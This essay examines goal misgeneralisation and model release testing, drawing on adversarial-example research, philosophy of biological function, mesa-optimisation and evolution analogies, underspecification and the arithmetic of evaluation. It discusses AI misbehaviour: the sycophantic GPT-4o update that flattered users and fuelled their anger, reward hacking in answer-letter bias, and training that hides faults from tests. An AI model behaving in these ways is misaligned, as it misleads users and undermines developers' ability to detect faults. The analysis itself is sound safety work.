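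Some models still solved the problems and then gave the wrong letter. A numerical check found the right number in the reasoning, followed by a wrong choice, in 19% of the answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When a second language model was used to judge the answers, the figure was 66%. This method also found many such cases among weak models that had trained on shuffled answers, so the lower figure is probably safer. Even 19% shows that some of the failure was not a loss of mathematical ability. By Shah and colleagues' test, the model could do what its designers wanted.

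The habit of choosing A sometimes spread to other questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A on 27% of 50 general-knowledge questions before training and on 77% afterwards. When asked a single question about a moral choice 50 times, it picked the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers undid the habit in some models, but in two of its three runs the Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

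Mishra and colleagues call this "reward hacking" in their title but describe the failure as goal misgeneralisation, which fits better because no reward was wrong. Their training schedule may also have contributed to the failure. The models at first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and reasoned before choosing only in the last stage. In the early stages, learning to choose A was presumably much easier than learning to do the arithmetic without any working.

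### Whether adversarial examples are bugs

In an earlier experiment on image classifiers, researchers tried to distinguish malfunction from working as designed. An *adversarial example* is an image with a change that people hardly notice but that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers make these mistakes because they have learned patterns that really do predict the right answer, though many people had considered the mistakes aberrations.

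"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function f that assigns a number to each image x. With labels y of +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.3 and a small change to any image can shift f by 0.5 in either direction. The opponent can then lower the average to −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. Training a classifier for accuracy does not penalise it for using such a feature.

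To test whether these features exist in real images, the researchers built training sets whose labels looked wrong to a person. For example, they chose the label "cat" for a picture of a dog, then altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
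|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a randomly chosen class, and labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class, and labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would get 10% right. The last row is more striking because all the dogs in that dataset had the same wrong label. A classifier that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would have given that label to every dog in the test. The new classifiers could do well only by using the faint patterns that the alterations had introduced. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

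Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of ordinary, robust features in the altered images could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random labels. Most of that accuracy remains unexplained, and the result with fixed labels is less open to this objection because the visible features there indicate the wrong class.

Some adversarial examples do seem to be bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that would fool one classifier but not others trained for the same task. His alterations fooled a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his alterations, the new classifier got only 2.5% of normal test images right, apparently because the alterations contained nothing useful to learn. Ilyas and colleagues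 replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause.

Nakkiran also produced the weakness in a task with no fragile features, by training too long on noisy labels. The images were almost entirely black or white, with a little noise, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The classifier was robust after one pass through the data, but training it until it had fitted nearly every wrong label made it so fragile that a tiny change to an image could reverse almost any answer.

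Crawford and colleagues separate the two kinds of example by retraining the same network from other random seeds. If an alteration fools one of the trained networks but barely affects the others, they treat it as a bug in that network. About 64% of successful alterations had little effect on the other networks under the weakest attack they tried, compared with 0.2% under an attack eight times as strong.

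The association would need this comparison between runs to tell a bad run from a bad procedure. But the comparison does not make the first copy defective by Floridi and colleagues' standard, because every copy probably has its own blind spots, so having some is normal for the type. Strong attacks exploit what all the copies share, which could come from the images or from the way every copy learned.

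Ilyas and colleagues thought the images were largely responsible. As evidence, they built another dataset that kept only the features used by a robust classifier, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier that resisted attacks. This result has not held up well. When Crawford and colleagues replicated it, such a classifier got 42.2% right under a weak attack, compared with 3.7% for a normal one. Under a stronger attack it got 2.0%, while a classifier trained directly on adversarial examples got 61.6%. The fragile features had returned, and the researchers concluded that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data.

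Other work also gives the training method a larger role. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features help when a network learns from labels but are of little use to three methods that learn from images without labels. They call these features shortcuts of the particular training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute at least part of the weakness to networks representing more features than they have dimensions, so that many small changes can add up and disturb a seemingly unrelated feature. They note that researchers still disagree on the mechanism.

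Whether designers should want a model to use non-robust features depends on where it will be used. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained classifiers on medical images. On one set of tissue images, discouraging the use of these features lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions of the same images with noise, blur and similar distortions. A hospital whose images always looked like the training data would therefore have reason to prefer the less robust model. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), though, non-robust features can also mislead a model on ordinary, unaltered images.

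### Whether to blame the data or the procedure

In the clearest of these cases, people can still disagree about whether anything malfunctioned, even if they all agree that the run followed its plan and scored well but then failed to generalise and did not produce the intended behaviour.

One view is that nothing malfunctioned. The CoinRun agent did what the reward required in every training level, and no reward depended on the difference between the coin and the end of the level. The agent that preferred the yellow gem after being trained on yellow lines is an even better example. Langosco and colleagues count its choice as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things. Two designers with different wishes could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same run, and it seems odd to say that the run malfunctioned for one and not the other.

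If this view is right, designers should change the data, for example by putting coins in other places, shuffling the answers or collecting messages from leaseholders. The CoinRun result suggests that a few such examples may be enough. But designers have to think of the relevant difference first, and they cannot anticipate every difference between training and the world, as Ngo objected to Wentworth.

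Sometimes the training data do distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training it had received rewards for apples and never for shields, but an agent that valued shields too highly still did well enough. Training in episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. The agent that went to the corner of the maze when the cheese was merely nearby is a similar case.

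The opposing view is that inductive bias is part of the training procedure, and its designers chose it. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy to include the learning algorithm along with the objective and the data. Their lemma assumes that the strategy may produce any agent that does best in training, but real procedures favour some of these agents over others. Brown and Young's agents had systematic preferences, and different language models learned different policies from the same questions with the answer at A. A procedure that consistently resolves an ambiguity in a way its designers do not want is arguably faulty.

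This verdict leads to other remedies, such as starting from a different model, changing the network, reordering the stages of training or adding a penalty for relying on fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues deny that adversarial examples are bugs, but they too conclude that robust and interpretable models will need "human priors" built explicitly into training. The medical images show that such a change can reduce accuracy. Designers would also have to check the new bias in situations outside the training data, since models with equal test scores can behave differently there.

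The designers could say in their defence that they chose the network without knowing which goal it would favour, much as they chose a random seed. That excuse is reasonable when nobody could have predicted the result. It weakens as methods like Brown and Young's improve, or when the designers have seen the same bias in earlier runs.

Floridi and colleagues' condition for a misfunction offers a way to decide between the two views. They ask whether a comparable type could do the same job without the unwanted effect. The larger Qwen2.5 models could do so for the questions with the answer at A, so a team that could have used them but chose Llama 3.1-8B has some reason to blame its procedure. For the yellow line, no procedure could have determined from the training mazes alone whether the designers cared about colour or shape, so blaming the network would be unfair.

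In the leaseholders' case, a network trained only on the 1,000 tenants' messages would have no basis for connecting the word "leaseholder" with who pays. A language model already trained on text about leases might make the connection without any examples from leaseholders. If the association found that such a model handled leaseholders correctly after the same training, it could fairly blame its choice of model. Adding some leaseholders' messages might still be the cheaper fix.

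## What a selection process selects for

We can judge whether the housing model did its job by asking the association what the job was. A frog that snaps at small dark things has no designer to ask, but biologists still say that hearts are for pumping blood and that diseased hearts malfunction. Philosophers have tried to explain how such statements can be true without a designer. Their explanation is relevant to machine learning because training, like natural selection, keeps what works, so a habit that a model has learned might be "for" something its designers never had in mind.

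### Functions without a designer

On the *selected-effects* account, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits the philosopher Larry Wright with the first developed defence of this idea. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

- Z is a consequence of X being there.
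- X is there because it does Z.

The first condition makes it hard to see how anything could malfunction, because pumping is not a consequence of a heart that cannot pump. The second condition is too broad. If a man grips a pole and an electric current through his body stops him letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but conducting electricity is hardly its function.

Karen Neander, another philosopher, looked to an organism's ancestors instead. She defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that contributed to the ancestors' *inclusive fitness* (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives) and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Past hearts helped their owners by pumping, so pumping is still the function of a heart that cannot pump, and that heart is malfunctioning.

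This standard is purely descriptive. A tapeworm's hooks can function perfectly well even if nobody has reason to want them to. Some philosophers prefer to define a part's function as its contribution to an activity of the larger system. Some of them argue that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, while others treat malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count learning or conditioning as selection, along with natural selection over many generations, but they have not agreed on how broad the definition should be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that the training of large language models qualifies. Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters instead of choosing among many individuals, so it fits only a fairly broad definition. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right,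 a disposition inside a trained model can have its own function, which depends on how that disposition improved the training score.

### Small balls and red balls

A trait usually has many effects and properties, and selection may have favoured it for only one of them. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy. In *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, Artiga (2011) describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels. The layers between the levels have holes, which are larger in the upper layer. The child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, then shakes the toy. All the small balls end up at the bottom, and all of them happen to be red.

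In Sober's example, balls fall through holes that only the small ones fit, and all the small balls are red. There is *selection of* red balls and of small balls, because the balls that reach the bottom have both properties. But there is *selection for* smallness only, because the balls got through the holes by being small. Sober's test is to change one property and keep everything else the same. A large red ball would have stayed at the top, while a small ball of any other colour would have fallen to the bottom.

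Biologists can reason in the same way about a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. The coat spread because it was warm, and it would have spread even if it had been light. So there was selection for warmth, and the weight came with it.

The same question applies to OpenAI's goblins. If playfulness raised the score and the creature words merely came with it, the goblins were incidental, like the colour of the balls in Sober's example. Sober's test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary noun and see whether the score changes.

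### The frog and the pellet

A leopard frog has poor eyesight and shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat, such things are often insects, which it eats. (Philosophers usually simplify the example by pretending that the frog eats only flies.) The frog also snaps at air-gun pellets fired past it.

Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its detector is supposed to detect. Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot determine this, a difficulty known as the *indeterminacy problem*. If flies and small dark moving things always turn up together, snapping at either is equally useful to the frog. We could therefore say that the detector's function is to detect flies or that it is to detect small dark moving things, and the pellet would be a false alarm only if the function is to detect flies.

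The standard reply uses Sober's distinction. Hearts make a thumping noise whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so hearts were selected for pumping and not for the noise, even though the two always occur together. The reply works as long as one of the effects made no difference to survival. In the frog's case, all the candidate effects made a difference. By responding to small dark moving things, the detector helped frogs to catch flies, and so to get food. Neander gives a similar example of an antelope gene that alters the animal's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture. Each step helped the gene to spread, so there was selection for all of them.

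Many philosophers have tried to pick out one step by asking further "what if" questions. If the small dark things had all been pellets, the detector would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. On this reasoning, the detector must be for flies.

Artiga argues that this misuses Sober's test. In the toy, we can change the colour of a small ball and it still ends up at the bottom, but if we change only what flies look like, the frogs probably starve. The argument reaches its conclusion only if we also change the frog's detector, and then it is no longer about what caused the detector that frogs actually have.

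The argument would also make the answer depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose flies had lacked the proteins frogs need. Frogs might then have evolved to hunt another animal that had those proteins, unless it was poisonous or too fast to catch. It's hard to see why the speed of some other animal should determine what a real frog's detector signals.

Ruth Millikan and Neander propose different ways to choose. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, in this case the prey-catching system. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Her critics reply that a meal also helped only if the fly was uninfected and no crow was nearby. Her reasoning could therefore give the signal an absurdly specific meaning, such as "uninfected food with no crow about".

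Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. A frog's eyes and brain cannot respond to the nutritional value of a fly, so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. They respond to small dark moving things, which she takes to be what the signal means. Her critics ask why it doesn't instead mean the pattern of light on the retina, which is an even more immediate cause. Neander answers that selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that many philosophers think this answer fails.

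| What the detector signals | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a fly with no food value |
|---|---|---|
| A small dark moving thing (Neander) | Correct | Correct |
| A fly | Mistaken | Correct |
| Frog food (Millikan) | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Even if the frog is mistaken about the pellet, it has not necessarily malfunctioned. Its visual system is working as it always has, and the frog would still catch a passing fly. Neander therefore finds it strange to say that the frog has made an error at all. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. That frog has lost an ability that selection favoured, so its detector malfunctions on both Millikan's and Neander's views.

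Bergman suggests that there may be no single right answer about what the healthy frog's detector signals. Millikan and Neander disagree even about which answer a good theory should give, and he thinks the best explanation is that the signal is indeterminate. "Pellets" is still a wrong answer on every version of the theory, because catching pellets never helped a frog. In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman proposes judging theories that allow several meanings by the same criteria as their rivals, including whether they can explain how a signal can be wrong.

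The agent that ran past the coin is in a similar position to the healthy frog. Running right and reaching the coin both helped strengthen its habit in training, and it kept its skills when researchers moved the coin. Nothing in the agent had malfunctioned, judged by selected effects.

When the researchers moved the coin in a few training levels, most of the resulting agents went for it. This showed how to get an agent that looks for coins, which is useful to know. But Artiga's warning applies here too. The changed levels produced different agents, so the result could not show what the first agents' habit had been for.

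### Birth control, masturbation and genes that cheat

Humans have become the standard example of products of a selection process that pursue their own goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses humans to introduce a distinction between two kinds of optimiser. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Under this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it was one.

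Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the model it produces might be one too, for example if the model compares plans before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the *base optimiser* and the second a *mesa-optimiser*. The goal a mesa-optimiser uses to choose among its plans can differ from the training objective even if both lead to the same behaviour in training. Inner misalignment originally meant this mismatch, so the term applied only to models that are themselves optimisers. Its usual meaning is broader.

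In the analogy, evolution is the base optimiser, and to a first approximation it selects for inclusive fitness. Plants only follow fixed heuristics from evolution, but people also make plans, and hardly anyone plans to make their genes more common. When people find new ways to get what they want, their inclusive fitness can therefore be very low. Deciding not to have children is a possible example. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the comparison to withstand intense scrutiny. They describe it as an "evocative analogy" and, only to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

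Wentworth divides the human examples differently, in line with his argument that bad behaviour comes from either a wrong objective or an imperfect optimiser. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting them could not have reduced anyone's fitness there, and a perfect optimiser need not have removed the desire. He therefore classes birth control as an outer failure, in which ancestral fitness was the wrong objective for producing fitness in the modern environment.

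Masturbation, by contrast, was available throughout human evolution. Wentworth presumes that it wasted a little effort, but too little for evolution to remove it quickly, and that a fitter human probably wouldn't do it. He therefore classes it as an inner failure, caused by incomplete optimisation. He offers no evidence that it reduced fitness, and if it didn't, it would not be a failure of either kind.

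A couple's use of birth control to avoid having children counts as an outer failure for Wentworth and an inner failure for Hubinger and colleagues. They agree on what the couple did, but Wentworth includes the ancestral environment in the objective and Hubinger and colleagues do not. Under the amended version of Wentworth's argument, birth control is a generalisation error.

Some genes undermine selection more directly. Normally, each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an equal chance of reaching a given child. The self-favouring variants that Wentworth uses as his example of a failing optimiser beat those odds. While such a variant is rare, it will tend to spread if

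k(1 − c) > 1/2

where k is the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the variant and c is the proportion of offspring that the carrier loses because of it. Suppose that other members of the species have 10 offspring each and pass any given version of a gene to 5 of them. A carrier has only 8 offspring, so c is 0.2, but 90% of them inherit the variant. On average that is 7.2 offspring, and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is well above a half. The variant becomes more common even though it leaves its carriers with fewer young.

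By Wright's original formula, the variant's function would be to bias inheritance, because the variant is there as a result of doing that. Neander's definition excludes this function because the bias did not increase the fitness of the animals that carried the variant.

### Whether evolution tells us anything about training

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the whole comparison. He argues mainly against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable in many areas, just as the methods for keeping them aligned stop working. People who make this prediction often cite human evolution.

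Pope points out that evolution works on two levels. It changes the genome slightly each generation, and each brain then learns for a lifetime. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

According to Pope, ancient and modern humans are the results of two separate training runs, because a person alive today has learned from modern experience since birth. Nobody trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. Suppose the housing association had trained one model on tenants' messages and a new one on leaseholders' messages. A difference in their behaviour would give the association no evidence about how the first model would treat leaseholders.

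To repeat evolution's failure in the same way, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

- Deliberately build an inner optimiser whose own objective makes no mention of what people value.
- Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer one.
- Let it run without any supervision or limits.

He thinks that no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities.

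Pope's point about separate runs is a good objection to treating birth control as a case of a model behaving well in training and badly after release. But some generalisation error remains, in the genome. Evolution adjusted the genome, including the genes that influence what a brain finds rewarding. Those genes spread because they led to children under ancient conditions, and they now build brains in a world with contraceptives. The equivalent in machine learning would be a team that tuned its training procedure on one kind of data and then used it on another. Teams do reuse procedures, but the analogy is usually used to illustrate a different problem.

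*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets too high a standard, because if we ignored every precedent whose mechanism we understood and didn't find directly in AI, we would have to discard most arguments from precedent. This seems right about Pope's broadest claim, that we should not mention evolution even as an illustration, but his narrower claim still holds. Evolution shows that selecting for a result need not produce something that wants that result, but it is weak evidence of how often this will happen in training. Experiments with trained agents, such as the coin experiments, are much better evidence.

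Other critics deny that humans are an example of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased human fitness. If intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the remains of civilisations that died out this way, such as dinosaur civilisations. We have found none, but this is weak evidence because we know of only one species that has built a civilisation. Past reproductive success is also a poor guide to what people will do now that reliable contraception exists.

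*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* raises an objection that follows more directly from Sober's distinction. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait, and the things selected for are more specific. If the analogy with evolution holds at all, it suggests that AI systems will tend to do what training selected them to do. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths made a similar point about the frog when they criticised the argument about red triangles. They noted that the argument would make the frog's signal mean "something that increases fitness". The same reasoning would give every signal in nature that meaning, which would make the answer useless.

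The objection holds for humans, who still eat and seek sex much as selection led their ancestors to do, but it is less reassuring to a designer. The coin-collecting agent also did something specific that training had strengthened, and it ran to the wrong place. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one speaker argues that developers routinely succeed in training systems for very specific tasks. That is true, but training for X and getting X is reassuring only if X is what the developers wanted, rather than something that merely accompanied it in the training data.

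### Judging a process that nobody intended

A heart can malfunction because it has a function, which comes from the effects that earlier hearts were selected for. No earlier process selected natural selection for producing fit organisms, so natural selection has no such function, and it makes little sense to say that evolution malfunctioned.

Two of the four standards do not apply to natural selection. It has no plan, so it cannot fail to execute one. Even genes that bias their own inheritance are not errors in execution, because nobody set rules for inheritance. Natural selection also has no intended outcome, so birth control is not a failure to achieve one.

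Biologists can still ask questions like those about optimisation and generalisation if they choose fitness as the measure. They can ask whether a fitter organism was possible, or whether a virus that spreads well among rodents on one Pacific island would also spread on the mainland. Both questions are useful and have factual answers, but a poor result on either would not mean that the process had gone wrong.

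Gradient descent works in a similar way to selection, but people chose it and set it up for a purpose, and that purpose can settle questions that selection leaves open. If an engineer built a mechanical frog to keep flies out of a kitchen and it snapped at pellets, we could ask the engineer whether that was a mistake. We would not need to decide between Millikan and Neander. A habit in a trained model can therefore be a fault even when it does exactly what training selected it to do, if the designers wanted something else. The selected-effects account would still explain how the model acquired the habit.

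Designers can also change the conditions and train again. The association can add leaseholders' messages to its data and compare the new model with the old one, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with contraceptive pills available in the Stone Age to see how people would differ.

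## Choosing which trained model to release

Suppose the association adds leaseholders' messages to its data and trains a second model. Someone must then decide which model, if either, will handle residents' requests. Testing and release form one part of the training procedure, and the function of this part is to reject models that training got wrong. It fails if it releases a bad model or rejects a good one. It can succeed even when every earlier part has failed, provided the people in charge are willing to release nothing.

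### What different tests can detect

A *held-out test* uses examples that engineers set aside before training, usually at random from the same collection. It can show that a model has memorised its training examples or still confuses leaks with power cuts but, as the association found, it cannot reveal a habit that matters only in situations missing from the whole collection.

A *stress test* checks a particular behaviour on inputs that engineers choose for the purpose. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds. A stratified test scores the model separately on different groups, such as tenants and leaseholders. A shifted test changes the whole set of inputs, for example by using messages from another city. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and compares the model's two outputs.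 The association could have taken 100 requests from tenants, changed "tenant" to "leaseholder" in each, and seen the model book the same 100 visits. That test needs no messages from real leaseholders, but engineers have to suspect that the model might ignore the difference before they would think to run it.

An *A/B test* gives the new model to some users and the old one to others, then compares the results. Real users supply the situations, so engineers don't have to foresee them. But which model does better depends on what the developer measures. A leaseholder who gets a free visit from a plumber will probably be delighted, so a count of satisfied residents could favour the association's worst model.

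Expert reviewers can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure, but they see relatively few outputs and may not be able to explain what is bothering them.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 why a held-out score is a poor basis for choosing between models. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models with similar held-out scores. These models may still behave differently on other kinds of input, because inductive bias and chance determine any behaviour that the data don't.

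In one experiment, 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers were trained identically except for the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If accuracy on the pixelated photographs follows a bell curve, we would expect the best of the 50 to get about 25% right and the worst about 14%.

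The researchers found no clear correlation between a classifier's score on ordinary photographs and its score on altered ones. A team that released the classifier with the best ordinary score would therefore have chosen its performance on pixelated images more or less at random. A larger classifier, first trained on another collection of images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs. Its scores still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with about 0.1 on ordinary ones.

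D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with a medical model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than it did on the standard test. Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable for every familiar camera differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

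These classifiers are old, but the problem persists. More recent evidence comes from a 2026 experiment by Crawford and colleagues, in which most weak attacks on one network barely affected others trained from different seeds.

Choosing between runs helps only if at least one of them has learned the right thing. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases in which the training data favour the wrong pattern. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgement, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out images. Training more copies would probably have produced more classifiers that relied on ink. When the data fit the right and wrong patterns about equally well, a stress test can identify a better model with little or no loss in the ordinary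 score.

### How many bad models get through

Even a fairly good test can leave a developer with many bad models. Suppose a test flags 80% of bad models and 5% of good ones, and the developer rejects every model it flags. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are bad, 20 bad models and 855 good ones pass, so 2.3% of the models that pass are bad. If 500 of the candidates are bad, 100 bad models and 475 good ones pass, and the share rises to 17.4%.

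In general, if b is the share of candidates that are bad, m is the share of bad models that the test misses, and f is the share of good models that it wrongly flags, then

share of passing models that are bad = bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The test is equally accurate in both examples, and the difference comes entirely from training. A developer with a good record of releases may therefore have good training but mediocre tests, and could release more bad models if a new training method produces more bad candidates.

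Adding a second test helps only if it catches bad models that the first one misses. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first, the two make their mistakes independently, and the developer rejects any model that either test flags. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are bad, only about 0.5% of the models that pass both tests are bad, but the developer also rejects almost 10% of the good ones.

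Developers seldom know m for real models, because they may never discover the faults that their tests missed. They could estimate it by deliberately training some models to have faults and counting how many pass the tests, but the estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault they had planted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that had passed several tests but made the model noticeably more *sycophantic* (too eager to please). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy, so the update failed by the standard of intention.

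OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model for launch. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

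Several changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.6 points, and with any two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it. These figures are invented. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we can't tell how much each of the real changes contributed.

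The combined model then went through the company's review:

| Type of check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions | Results generally looked good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style |
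| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' subjective impressions, even though the measurements were favourable. It chose to launch, largely because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the model was clearly not behaving as OpenAI had expected. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

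The fault in training was probably in the objective, because the combined rewards appear to have favoured sycophancy more than the designers wanted. Nothing in OpenAI's account points to a bug or a weak optimiser. The faulty objective explains why the model was sycophantic, but not why the company released it.

The A/B test was meant to find out whether users liked the model, and it arguably did. Testing with more users would have measured their approval more precisely but would not have shown whether that approval was a problem. The offline evaluations should have included a test for sycophancy but did not, even though people at the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

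The decision to release the model is harder to judge. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that takes its title from OpenAI's, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. OpenAI came to a similar view, describing the launch as "the wrong call". In OpenAI's defence, the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and a company that waited until nobody felt uneasy might never release anything.

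Vague unease can be useful evidence. Suppose 10% of candidates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. A candidate that makes them uneasy has a 25% chance of being bad. That might not justify cancelling an update, but it would justify asking the testers what bothered them and delaying the launch until someone had looked into it.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

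### How a test becomes part of the objective

In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings as a reward, since it had been collecting them for years. Because training now rewarded these ratings, the A/B tests partly measured whether the model had learned to earn them, and could no longer provide independent evidence that the ratings were a good guide.

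A test can influence the result even if nobody uses it as a reward. If a procedure produces only bad models, each with a 20% chance of passing the final test, a team that keeps training new models until one passes has an 89% chance of getting one within ten attempts. The team has then optimised for passing the test without calculating any gradients from it. This is best-of-n selection, with trained models in place of answers and the test as the proxy reward. The objective that shaped the released model therefore includes both the reward in training and the test used to choose it.

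Engineers can produce the same effect more gradually by adjusting the data after every disappointing result, because they learn which changes raise the test score. Some of those changes will also improve the model, while others may only make its faults harder for the test to detect. A test that has never influenced a decision gives the cleanest evidence, but developers who reject a model because of a test have begun to use that test for selection.

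Training directly against a test can therefore make a release safer or more dangerous, as the next table shows. In every row, the test wrongly flags 5% of good models.

| Situation | Candidates that are bad | Bad models that pass | All candidates that pass | Passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10% | 20% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Worse training, same test | 50% | 20% | 57.5% | 17.4% |
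| Training against the test hides faults | 10% | 80% | 93.5% | 8.6% |
| Training against the test removes most faults and hides some of the rest | 2% | 80% | 94.7% | 1.7% |

In both of the last two rows, the test has become much worse at catching bad models. In one of them, the developer is still better off than before because training has removed most of the bad candidates. In both cases, the developer sees only that about 94% of models now pass, which looks like an improvement. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs another test that played no part in training.

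### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a model at the release stage, where it had earlier let the GPT-4o update through. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that the company scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help.

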